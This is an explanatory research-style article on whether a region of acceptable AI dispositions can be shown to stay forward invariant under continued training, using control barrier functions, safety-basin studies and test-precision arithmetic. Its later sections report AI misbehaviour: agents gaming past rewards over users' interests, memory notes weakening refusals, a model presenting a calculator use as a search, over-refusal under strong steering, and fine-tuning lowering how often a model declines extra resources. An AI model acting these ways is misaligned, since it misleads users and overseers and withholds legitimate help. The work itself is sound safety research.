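# Can acceptable values be shown to stay forward invariant under continued training?

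## What is a forward invariant set, and how is one proved?

A forward invariant set is a set of states that a system, once inside, never leaves under its own dynamics. Mathematicians have studied such sets since the 1940s. If a system's safe states form a forward invariant set and the system starts in it, the system will always stay safe. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering aircraft, reactors and robots, relies on such sets because they can establish safety without simulating every possible future. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveyed a literature that by then ranged from constrained control to robustness analysis and optimization.

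Forward invariance matters for AI because models usually keep changing after they are first trained. Developers train them further on new data, some systems keep learning while in use, and an agent with access to its own code could modify itself. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way over a range of situations, including untested ones. The acceptable region is the set of all model states whose dispositions meet some stated standard. If that region were forward invariant under the training process, further training could not turn an acceptable model into an unacceptable one. It would also be enough to prove forward invariance for a smaller set inside the region, as long as that set contains the current model.

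### Staying inside, settling down, coming back

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define a set C as forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C for as long as the trajectory exists. ("Positively invariant" means the same thing.) A single trajectory that starts in C and leaves it is therefore enough to show that C is not forward invariant.

People easily confuse forward invariance with stability, which means convergence to a resting point. Ames and colleagues distinguish them using terms from computer science. Invariance is a safety property (bad things do not happen), while convergence is a liveness property (good things eventually happen). Neither implies the other. In the system dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y, every trajectory converges to the origin, but the unit disc is not invariant because a trajectory that starts on its edge at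 (0, 1) reaches about x = 3.7 before returning. Under steady rotation about the origin, every disc centred on the origin is invariant, but no trajectory that starts away from the origin converges.

A proof of stability can also provide invariant sets. A standard way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that only decreases along trajectories. As Blanchini and Miani (2008) point out in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, the states below any fixed level of such a function form a positively invariant set. But the Lyapunov function determines the shape of these sets, which may be very different from the region of interest.

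A forward invariant set need not attract points outside it. Under steady rotation, the disc is invariant, but a point outside it circles outside forever. An invariance proof for such a set is of little use once an unmodelled shock has pushed the system out, because the system may never return.

### Nagumo's condition

Checking the definition directly would mean solving the equations of motion from every starting point. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo found a condition that avoids this. In the informal version given by Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020) in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, a closed set is positively invariant if and only if, at each point of its boundary, the velocity points into the set or along the boundary. A continuous path cannot leave the set without crossing its boundary, so only the boundary needs checking.

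To turn this into a calculation, describe the set with a barrier function h, a function of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For a system dx/dt = f(x), the chain rule gives the rate at which h changes along a trajectory:

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x)

Nagumo's condition is that dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. Checking it requires the velocity f and the gradient of h, but not a solution of the equations.

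The test requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. For example, h = x and h = x³ both describe the set x ≥ 0, and a system with constant velocity −1 leaves that set. With h = x, dh/dt = −1 at the boundary, so the system fails the test, as it should. With h = x³, dh/dt = −3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the system passes even though it leaves the set. Ghorbal and Sogokon also warn about sets defined by several constraints at once, whose boundaries have corners.

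Solutions must also be unique. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated Nagumo's original German paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Nagumo's basic condition guarantees only that at least one solution stays inside the set. To guarantee that all solutions stay, he required either a strict inequality at the boundary or a bound on how fast the velocity can change between a point outside the set and the nearest point in it. The equation dx/dt = √|x| with the set x ≤ 0 shows why the basic condition is not enough. The velocity at the boundary point 0 is zero, which satisfies the condition, and the solution x = 0 stays in the set. But x = t²/4 solves the same equation from the same starting point and leaves the set.

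### Barrier functions

Nagumo's condition is silent about the interior, which is awkward for anyone designing a controller: the system may approach the edge at any speed so long as it stops dead on arrival. Some later methods went too far the other way and demanded dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set. As Ames and colleagues note, that is stronger than necessary, because then h can never fall at all and every smaller level set becomes invariant too. The modern compromise is

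dh/dt ≥ −αh

with α a positive constant. (The general version replaces αh by any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Deep inside the set, where h is large, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, the inequality turns back into Nagumo's. Integrating it gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so an h that starts positive never reaches zero in finite time.

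If the inequality also holds in a neighbourhood outside the set, the set attracts nearby states. Outside the set h is negative, so −αh is positive and h must rise. A system that noise or a modelling error has pushed out will therefore drift back. For compact sets with a well-behaved boundary, Ames and colleagues report that the general version of the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so requiring it does not rule out any such set that is forward invariant.

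Training proceeds in steps, so the discrete-time version matters more here. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) has it in its usual form:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

With γ = 0.1, a state at h = 0.5 can fall no lower than 0.45 in one step. After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, so it never goes negative. Smaller values of γ keep the state further from the edge.

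Nagumo's boundary condition does not imply invariance for discrete-time systems as it does for continuous-time ones, as Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019) note in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, a paper on safety guarantees for teams of robots. A discrete-time system can jump from inside the set to outside it without landing on the boundary, so the inequality has to hold at every point of the set.

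Ahmadi and colleagues also present their own discrete condition as necessary for invariance, which is slightly too strong. Their condition forbids h from dropping from a positive value to exactly zero in one step, but this can happen in an invariant set. For example, the interval [−1, 1] is invariant under a rule that sends all its points to the endpoint 1, where h = 0. Allowing γ = 1 fixes this but makes the condition trivial, because it becomes h(next) ≥ 0, which only restates invariance.

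### Sets that someone has to defend

So far the system has run by itself, but usually there is also an input, such as a steering angle, a brake or a dose. A set is controlled invariant if, from every point in it, some available input keeps the system inside. The corresponding tool is the control barrier function, a function h for which at every state at least one input satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh. This inequality also suggests a controller that keeps the input an existing controller proposes if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise replaces it with the closest input that does. For the systems Ames and colleagues treat, the inequality is linear in the input, so finding that closest input is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve again at every moment.

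A safe set can contain states from which no choice of inputs will keep the system in the set. Suppose a car is heading for a wall, the safe set is every state in which the car has not hit the wall, and the brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the wall at that speed, it is still in the safe set, but it will crash whatever the driver does. Removing all such states leaves the viability kernel, which is the set of starting states from which some choice of inputs keeps the system in the safe set forever.

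*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) analyzes a less obvious case, a lake beside a farm. The lake must not become eutrophic (choked by excess nutrients), and the farmers must stay in business. Some states satisfy both constraints but lie outside the kernel, so even the most severe control cannot prevent a later violation. A guarantee can therefore cover only states that can be kept acceptable, not every state that is acceptable now. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) formally defines the kernel and notes that computing it is not easy in general.

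### Training as a dynamical system

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Write θ for the list of all of them. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network does on the training data, and its gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore steps the other way:

θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is the step size, or learning rate. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) treats this rule as a discrete-time dynamical system, a map from each point of weight space to the next, with the local minima of the loss among its fixed points. In the language of control, θ is the state and the update u = −η∇L(θ) is the input.

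Shrinking the step size towards zero gives gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which is much easier to analyse. Gradient descent is the Euler discretization of this flow, as *An Augmented Backward-Corrected Projector Splitting Integrator for Dynamical Low-Rank Training* (2025) notes. It computes the velocity once, follows it in a straight line for a time η, then computes it again. Real training also estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data, so each update is noisy.

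Fine-tuning is the same process started from weights that are already trained, with new data and therefore a new L. In online learning, data keep arriving while the system is in use, so L keeps changing. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes training as "non-autonomous", meaning that the rule of motion changes with time, because the optimizer, the data and the learning signal evolve together.

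They also trained a simulated running robot with three reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, and injected a single spike in the learning rate. All three had performed comparably before the spike, but PPO then collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 carried on. The experiment measured performance rather than values, but it illustrates why a region of weight space is invariant only relative to a particular update rule, and why a proof for one algorithm need not hold for another.

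### A disc and a target

The smallest useful example has two weights. Let the loss be L(θ) = ½|θ − c|², where c is the point that the training data favour. Gradient flow is then dθ/dt = c − θ, a steady pull towards c. Let the acceptable region be the unit disc, with h = 1 − |θ|². The chain rule gives

dh/dt = −2θ · (c − θ) = 2|θ|² − 2θ · c

On the boundary, |θ| = 1, so dh/dt = 2 − 2θ · c. This is smallest at the boundary point nearest c, where it equals 2 − 2|c|.

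Suppose c is at distance 0.5 from the origin. At the worst boundary point dh/dt = 1, so the flow points inward along the whole boundary and the disc is invariant. The barrier inequality holds everywhere with α = 1, including outside the disc, so the disc is also attracting. The stricter condition that h never decreases would fail here, because a model that starts at the origin moves to c and its h falls from 1 to 0.75, even though it is never at risk of leaving the disc.

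If c is instead at distance 2 from the origin, then dh/dt = −2 at the boundary point nearest c, so the disc is not invariant. A model that starts at the origin leaves the disc at time ln 2, about 0.7. Nagumo's condition fails only on the arc within 60 degrees of the direction of c and holds on the other two thirds of the circle, so someone who checked only a few boundary points could easily miss the failure.

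An input can rescue the second case. Suppose a supervisor may add a correction to the velocity, and chooses the smallest one that restores dh/dt ≥ −h. Halfway to the edge, on the line towards c, the training process proposes a speed of 1.5 and the supervisor cuts it to 0.75. At 0.9 of the way the proposal is 1.1 and the supervisor allows about 0.11. At the edge the allowed speed is zero, and the model stops at the acceptable point closest to what the data favour. (Applied to gradient flow, this kind of correction goes by the name of safe gradient flow.)

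But the supervisor's corrections must be strong enough. At the point of the disc nearest c, the data push the model outward at speed 1. If corrections can have size 1 or more, the viability kernel is the whole disc. If they are capped at 0.9, the kernel is empty, because whatever the supervisor does, the model's position along the direction of c approaches or passes 1.1, so the model leaves the disc from every starting point.

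### What a finite step does to the proof

All of that was for gradient flow. Return to the safe case, c = 0.5, and drop to one dimension, so that the region is the interval from −1 to 1. Start at θ = −1. The velocity there is c − θ = 1.5, pointing straight into the region, and Nagumo's condition holds comfortably. Take one gradient step of size 1.5:

θ(next) = −1 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.25

The model has passed through the entire region and out the far side, where h = −0.5625. The loss fell on that step, from 1.125 to about 0.28, so the training curve would look normal. The next step lands at 0.125, back inside the region, and the iteration then converges to c.

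Starting points inside the boundary can escape too. From θ = −0.75, where h is 0.44, the same step lands at 1.125, and every start between −1 and −0.5 escapes. In this example the interval is invariant for step sizes up to 4/3, while gradient descent converges for any step size below 2. Training with a step size between 4/3 and 2 is therefore stable even though the interval is not invariant.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studies fixed-step gradient descent as a map in its own right, beginning with the loss ¼(x² − 1)², which has two equally good minima at −1 and +1 and a hump between them at 0. Gradient flow can never cross the hump, so the positive half-line is forward invariant under the flow. Gradient descent can cross it even with a step size of 0.5, which is well inside the range where Hofmann proves that the loss falls at every step. Starting from x = 1.8, it goes to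 −0.216 and then settles in the well around −1. Above a step size of about 1.6, even trajectories that had been bouncing around within one well can cross to the other. Above 2, the interval that had contained these trajectories is no longer invariant, and they can escape it.

In practice, training steps are too large to ignore the difference between gradient flow and discrete updates. Hofmann writes that neural networks are routinely trained at or beyond the local stability limit, the step size above which a quadratic approximation of the loss predicts divergence. In the experiments he cites, training on the full dataset increased the sharpest curvature of the loss until the step size in use reached that limit, then kept making progress while oscillating. An invariance proof for gradient flow therefore covers actual training only if it includes a bound on how far a real step can deviate from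 the flow. The discrete-time inequality avoids this problem, but it must be verified over the whole region at the step size in use.

### What every such proof assumes

Every proof of this kind needs a known set, known dynamics and a measurable state, all of which were given in the disc example.

A set is known when someone has written down h, which took one line for the disc. For acceptable dispositions, h would have to be a function of the weights that is negative for every unacceptable model, including those that behave well in tests.

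The dynamics are known if we know the update at each state, or at least a bound on all the updates that could occur there. The disc had one fixed target c, but the target of fine-tuning is unknown when the data hasn't been collected yet. Batch noise also adds a random part to the update, so the proof must either bound that part or give a guarantee that holds only with some probability.

The state is measurable if we can tell where the system is relative to the boundary. In robotics, the hard part is often sensing the robot's position accurately; given the position, the distance to the wall is simple arithmetic. Anyone with access to a neural network's weights can read them exactly, but it is hard to work out from them whether h is positive.

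## What would the region of acceptable dispositions be a region of?

A barrier function h for a language model could be defined on any of three things: the weights, the model's behaviour over some range of situations, or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally between input and output.

### Weights, behaviour and activations

Defining the region over a model's weights suits an analysis of training dynamics, because training changes the weights. But nobody can tell from looking at a weight what it contributes to the model's values. According to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), no single weight holds the safety-related information, and freezing a fraction of the weights during fine-tuning does not adequately preserve safety.

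Safety does not seem to have its own directions in weight space, where a direction is a fixed combination of many weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five open models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They found the main directions in which alignment training had moved the weights, then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of each update along the alignment directions improved maths more, or caused more harm, than keeping only the part along random directions. When they mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update, harmfulness and maths ability fell together. The alignment directions therefore seem to be ones in which any update has a large effect, whatever it teaches. These tests cover only linear subspaces, so a curved region could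 still separate good models from bad ones.

People judge acceptability by behaviour. We can choose a distribution of situations, let the specification score φ be the rate at which the model fails in them, and set h = δ − φ, where δ is the highest failure rate allowed. But an optimizer cannot edit behaviour directly. It changes weights, which changes behaviour in the situations covered by the training data and in many others.

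Activations lie between the two, since they depend on both the weights and the input. A classifier that reads them can detect trouble before the model produces any text. But what an activation means depends on the weights. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the example of reordering the hidden units of a two-layer network along with their connections. The new network computes the same function, but its activations are in a different order, so a classifier trained on the old activations may misjudge it. Ordinary training does not reorder units like this, but every update shifts the activations a little, so a boundary fitted to the current weights may be wrong after further training.

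Because training dynamics are defined on weights and the standard of acceptability is defined on behaviour, the acceptable region is the set of all weight settings whose behaviour meets that standard.

### The preimage problem

The set {θ : φ(θ) ≤ δ} is a preimage, the set of everything that a map sends into a given target. Unlike the formula for a disc, this definition gives almost no information about the set's shape.

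The acceptable region can have an odd shape even for a network with two weights. Suppose the network's output is f(x) = a·b·x, and call it acceptable if its output for x = 1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1. In behaviour space, the region is a short interval. In weight space, it consists of two disconnected curved strips, one with a and b both positive and one with both negative. Each strip is infinitely long, because a can grow without limit as long as b shrinks to match, and its thickness varies. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the first is about 0.07 from the nearest edge and the second is only 0.01 away. No behavioural test can tell the two networks apart, but an update of size 0.05 can push only the second out of the region.

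Real networks have many symmetries of this kind. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that a simple layered network has at least n! relabellings for each hidden layer of n units, and that these counts multiply across layers. A single hidden layer of ten units gives more than 3.6 million. In networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero), scaling one layer up and the next down also leaves the function unchanged, as with a and b. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) adds that when a network has more weights than it needs, the minima of the loss often form high-dimensional sets rather than isolated points.

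An invariance proof can ignore most of these copies, but it depends on how far the piece containing the current model extends in the directions training might push the model. Nobody has a formula for that distance in real language models, so researchers have used sampling instead.

### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, sampled the surroundings of four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They picked a random direction d in weight space and rescaled it so that, in each layer, it was as long as that layer's own weights. They then moved the model along it and measured

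f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where S is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. At α = 0.5, the perturbation in every layer is half as large as the layer itself. The test set was 80 harmful requests, and a keyword search decided whether each answer was a refusal.

Close to the original model, S barely changed, but further out it jumped in almost a single step and the model was no longer safe. Peng and colleagues named the flat part the "safety basin". *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) later defined the basin as the set of weights that have S at or below a threshold and are connected to the aligned model. This is one connected piece of an acceptable region, with h equal to the threshold minus S. Bach and colleagues also require the model to stay in the basin throughout training, not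 just at the end, which is forward invariance, though they don't use the term.

Peng and colleagues introduced a score called VISAGE to compare models. It is the average of 100 − S over perturbations with α drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and they averaged it over three random directions. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85.32 and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 scored 82.04. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 77.37 in one of the paper's tables and 73.26 in another, and the difference gives some idea of the precision.

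VISAGE is a poor guide to the distance from the edge because its formula averages only over points where S is below its maximum. By this formula, an ideal basin with S = 0 inside and S = 100 outside would score 100 however narrow it was. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave width for future work, but Bach and colleagues treat it as a measure of volume. In their experiments, Qwen-2.5-7B started at 78.5 and fell to between 48.8 and 65.5 after fine-tuning on 3,000 harmless examples, depending on how they chose the examples. They describe some of these runs as creating a narrower basin. But if the test and the threshold stay the same, the basin is a fixed set of weights, and fine-tuning moves the model to a worse spot without narrowing the basin. Bach and colleagues did not use VISAGE as a constraint during training because it requires safety tests along many directions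 and has no usable gradient.

The sharp edge is also a problem for barrier functions, because the barrier inequality slows the state only as h falls, and a refusal rate that stays flat and then collapses gives no warning. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found flat basins with steep walls when they marked each answer as pass or fail, but a smooth landscape when they scored the probabilities that the model assigned to answers. They also found pass/fail basins for maths, coding and general knowledge, whereas Peng and colleagues had thought the basin shape unique to safety. Chen and colleagues argue that rounding to pass or fail doesn't fully explain the basins, since inside a basin the model's wording often changes while its answers stay correct. Still, a score based on probabilities seems a better basis for h, even though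 it measures the model's behaviour less directly.

Flatness along random directions is also weak evidence about how close the nearest edge is. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, every capability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, found that safety survived large moves along the line between the unaligned and the aligned model, but only small ones in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. Their conclusion that any move orthogonal to this line is dangerous is too strong, because with billions of weights a random direction is almost exactly orthogonal to it, and the random directions that Peng and colleagues tested were safe for some distance.

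Finally, the basin depends on how safety is tested. Removing the default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) cut the VISAGE score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 from 74.11 to 20.78, although the weights did not change. Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B-chat on six jailbreak prompts, four of which worked, and found that some slightly perturbed versions of the model were much safer than the original. By that test, the aligned model was outside a region that contained some of these perturbed versions.

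### What a refusal rate leaves out

Keyword matching makes some simple mistakes that a better classifier would fix. Peng and colleagues noticed that a base model with no safety training scored better than it should have, because it repeated the system prompt and the keyword search counted the repetition as a refusal.

It would still leave a larger gap, because a refusal rate covers only requests that a model ought to refuse. Much of what people mean by good values shows up elsewhere, for example in whether a model is honest about its own mistakes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) presents 40 cases in which an agent could draw on a record of past actions and the feedback they received. One customer-service agent had learned that refunds bring good ratings, and offered refunds that nobody had asked for. A medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep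 breathing. Neither case contains a harmful request, so a refusal rate would miss both. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, chose the previously rewarded action over the interests of users or stakeholders in more than 60% of cases.

A single score is also easy to satisfy in a bad way, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, show a milder version of this with a method that steers a model away from harmful text. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, they raised the steering strength from 0.001 to 1:

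| Measure | Strength 0.001 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 28.0% | 76.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.7% | 37.8% |

Judged by attack success alone, the last column is the better model.

So the region needs several specification scores φ₁, …, φ_K, each with its own limit δ_k, and a model is acceptable only if it meets all of them. The obvious barrier function is the smallest of the differences b_k = δ_k − φ_k. That function has corners, where Nagumo's test needs extra care. Tran and colleagues use a smooth substitute to combine several constraints on activations, and the same formula would work here:

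B = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b_k)

B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that every constraint holds. B falls below that minimum by at most (ln K)/κ, which is about 0.026 for K = 14 constraints and κ = 100.

Adding more scores makes the region smaller, and with enough of them it may no longer contain the current model. Each score also adds sampling error, and no finite list of scores covers all the untested situations that a disposition includes. Someone must choose the scores and limits and decide whether they should ever change.

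### Memory and optimizer state

An agent's state can include more than its weights. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and these notes can change behaviour while the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software tasks and write down the strategies it had learned. With those notes in its context, the agent's refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. If the agent counts as acceptable without the notes but not with them, a region defined on weights alone would have to both include and exclude the same point.

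The effect of memory on an agent is hard to isolate because the incoming tasks change too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran an email agent on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, from the period before the company collapsed. The agent's violations accumulated over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory after different numbers of interactions and tested each copy with the same questions. They counted a violation only if the agent answered the same question safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something it had stored. The violation rate still tended to rise as the memory grew, although nobody was attacking the agent.

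*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in all eight models tested. Stored preferences such as impatience or thrift affected tool calls where they did not apply, degrading the settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. Removing the memory can undo much of the damage. In an ablation in *MemEvoBench* (2026), attack success dropped substantially when the models answered without the stored material.

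The state of such an agent therefore includes at least its weights and its memory. Memory is usually text, so h has no gradient with respect to it. The discrete-time barrier inequality still applies, because it involves only the values of h before and after a change.

Optimizer state matters for a different reason. It helps determine where training takes the weights next, although it has no effect on what the model does today. Suppose there is one weight, the region is θ ≤ 1, and the model is at 0.95. The optimizer keeps a velocity, which it multiplies by 0.9 at each step before adding the new gradient step. Suppose that gradient step is −0.02, away from the edge. If the velocity was zero, the weight moves to 0.93. If it was 0.1, the new velocity is 0.07 and the weight moves to 1.02, outside the region. As with the car heading for the wall, whether the system is safe depends on velocity as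 well as position.

Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of the gradient and its square for every weight. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives differential equations for the time-averaged path of optimizers that oscillate as they train. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) gives such equations for Adam, in which the weights and the average squared gradient evolve together. An invariance proof for Adam could start from these equations, but it would also have to bound the oscillations that the averaging removes.

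### Barriers on a single response

Some researchers have applied barrier functions and related tools to language models, but in a different space. They keep the weights fixed and treat the writing of one response as the dynamical system. The activations are the state, and each token (a word or piece of a word) is one step.

BarrierSteer, by Tran and colleagues, is one example. It trains small neural networks to separate the activations of safe responses from those of unsafe ones, and uses these classifiers as barrier functions. Whenever the activations violate the barrier inequality, BarrierSteer makes the smallest correction that restores it. The average success rate across nine kinds of attack fell from 51.2% to 0.8% on Ministral-8B and from 19.5% to zero on Gemma-2-9B. Attacks tailored to the defended model still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma, down from 70%. Tran and colleagues prove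 that the learned safe set is locally forward invariant under a one-step approximation of the dynamics. They note that this guarantee protects the generated text only if the classifiers have captured the intended property.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) works backwards from failure instead. Its method, BRT-Align, trains a network to estimate whether a partly written response will turn offensive if the model continues without intervention. If the network predicts that it will, BRT-Align nudges the activations towards safer values. The version trained by reinforcement learning gave 7 to 10 tokens of warning on average. On prompts that had previously led to offensive text, it made between 54% and 85% of responses inoffensive, depending on the model. The same offensive-language classifier defined failure for the training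 and graded the results, so these figures do not cover other kinds of harm.

Both methods restart with every response and leave the model's weights unchanged, so their guarantees cover only where a single response can go. Fine-tuning changes the network that produces the activations, but the barriers were fitted to the network before fine-tuning.

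## What would a boundary condition have to measure?

To keep a model inside such a region, a developer has to know before applying an update u whether h(θ + u) will still be zero or positive. Taylor's theorem gives a test for this that needs only measurements at the current weights and a bound on how sharply h can curve.

### A test for one update

If h were a perfectly straight slope, an update would change it by exactly ∇h·u. Curvature makes that prediction wrong. If the curvature of h is at most L in every direction, everywhere on the straight path from θ to θ + u, then the error is at most (L/2)|u|², so

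h(θ + u) ≥ h(θ) + ∇h·u − (L/2)|u|²

Nobody knows h(θ) exactly, but suppose the measured value is too high by at most ε. Subtracting ε gives a condition that guarantees an acceptable model after the update:

h(θ) − ε + ∇h·u − (L/2)|u|² ≥ 0

where h(θ) is now the measured value.

Suppose a model fails 3% of its test cases and the limit δ is 5%, so h = 0.02. Let ε = 0.015, ∇h·u = −0.002, L = 40 and |u| = 0.01. The curvature term is 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002, and the total is 0.02 − 0.015 − 0.002 − 0.002 = 0.001, so the update barely passes. An update twice as long in the same direction fails, because the slope term doubles to −0.004 and the curvature term quadruples to −0.008, bringing the total to −0.007. The longer update might still keep the model inside the region, but these measurements aren't enough to guarantee it.

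The same test works for a series of small steps if u is the total displacement since the last measurement. In the example, the model could move about 0.0116 in this direction before someone had to measure h again.

### Where the numbers would come from

The optimizer computes u, so its length is known exactly. To get h(θ), a developer runs the model on test cases, grades the responses and subtracts the failure rate from δ.

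The gradient is harder. When a model samples its responses at random, the probability of each response is a smooth function of the weights, and so is the failure rate φ. Its gradient is an average over sampled responses:

∇φ = average of F · ∇ log p(response)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and ∇h = −∇φ. Only the failures contribute to this average. A model that fails 3% of 10,000 cases supplies 300 useful responses, and a model that fails once in a million probably supplies none. The estimate also needs its own error allowance: in the example, an error of 0.1 in the slope along u would use up the spare 0.001. And if the model always picks its most likely next token, the failure rate on a fixed test set moves in jumps as the weights change, so it has no useful gradient at all.

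A developer could avoid computing the gradient and the curvature by applying the update to a copy of the model and measuring h on the copy, but the measurement would have to be very precise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a test of whether a model declines chances to expand its own resources, with 30 questions in six wordings each. At best, it could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points between two versions of a model. The update in the example changes h by only a few tenths of a point. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change of 0.2 points would take roughly 7,000 questions.

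L is the weakest of the four numbers because it has to hold along the whole path, while a developer can estimate the curvature of a smooth function at one point. On the flat part of the safety basins that Peng and colleagues sampled, a curvature estimate would be close to zero and would miss the steep edge. For h to fall from 0.02 to −0.5 over a distance of 0.01, starting where the gradient is zero, L must be at least 10,400 rather than 40. Even an update at right angles to ∇h can lower h through the curvature term.

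Control engineering has a precedent for ε. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) requires the controller to choose an input that is safe for every state consistent with the sensor reading. Such methods need a bound on how wrong the reading can be. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) assumes this bound is known, and an engineer can get it from the properties of the estimator. For a language model, statistics provides such a bound for sampling error, but not for the other errors that belong in ε.

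### Sampling error

The example's ε of 0.015 comes from testing 10,000 independent cases at 99% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, the failure rate measured on n independent cases falls short of the true rate by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 1% with n = 10,000 gives t ≈ 0.0152. Certifying a true rate of at most 5% therefore requires a measured rate of at most about 3.5%.

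Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true rate, so it is loose when failures are uncommon. An exact binomial calculation for 300 failures in 10,000 cases puts the true rate below about 3.4%, which reduces ε to about 0.004. With that value, the doubled update passes by 0.004. Getting the same ε from Hoeffding would take about 130,000 cases.

Both calculations require independent cases. Kaplan found that answers to different wordings of the same question were correlated enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and eight questions asked hundreds of times count as only eight independent cases. The confidence level also applies to a single measurement, not to a long series.

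A 5% limit would be absurd for severe behaviour, such as helping someone build a weapon. Suppose the limit is one in a million. A model exactly at that limit gets through n cases without a failure with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about three million cases. So certifying the limit at 95% confidence takes about three million cases and no failures. If one failure turns up, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. (Hoeffding's inequality would ask for 1.5 trillion.)

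### Tests that differ from use

A confidence bound covers only situations drawn in the same way as the test cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make test cases resemble real use by replaying recent ChatGPT conversations. They removed the old model's response, had the unreleased model write a new one, and used graders to count misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic.

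The forecasts were typically good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. If the limit had been 10 per 100,000, the forecast would have placed the model well inside the region when it was actually far outside. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live product. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

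The replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better on large changes, which are the ones that matter for a barrier function. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer than that assumption in eight.

Test cases also have to cover the settings people use when they run the model. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before answering, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the change in how often the model gave the aligned answer on the resource questions, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

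| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

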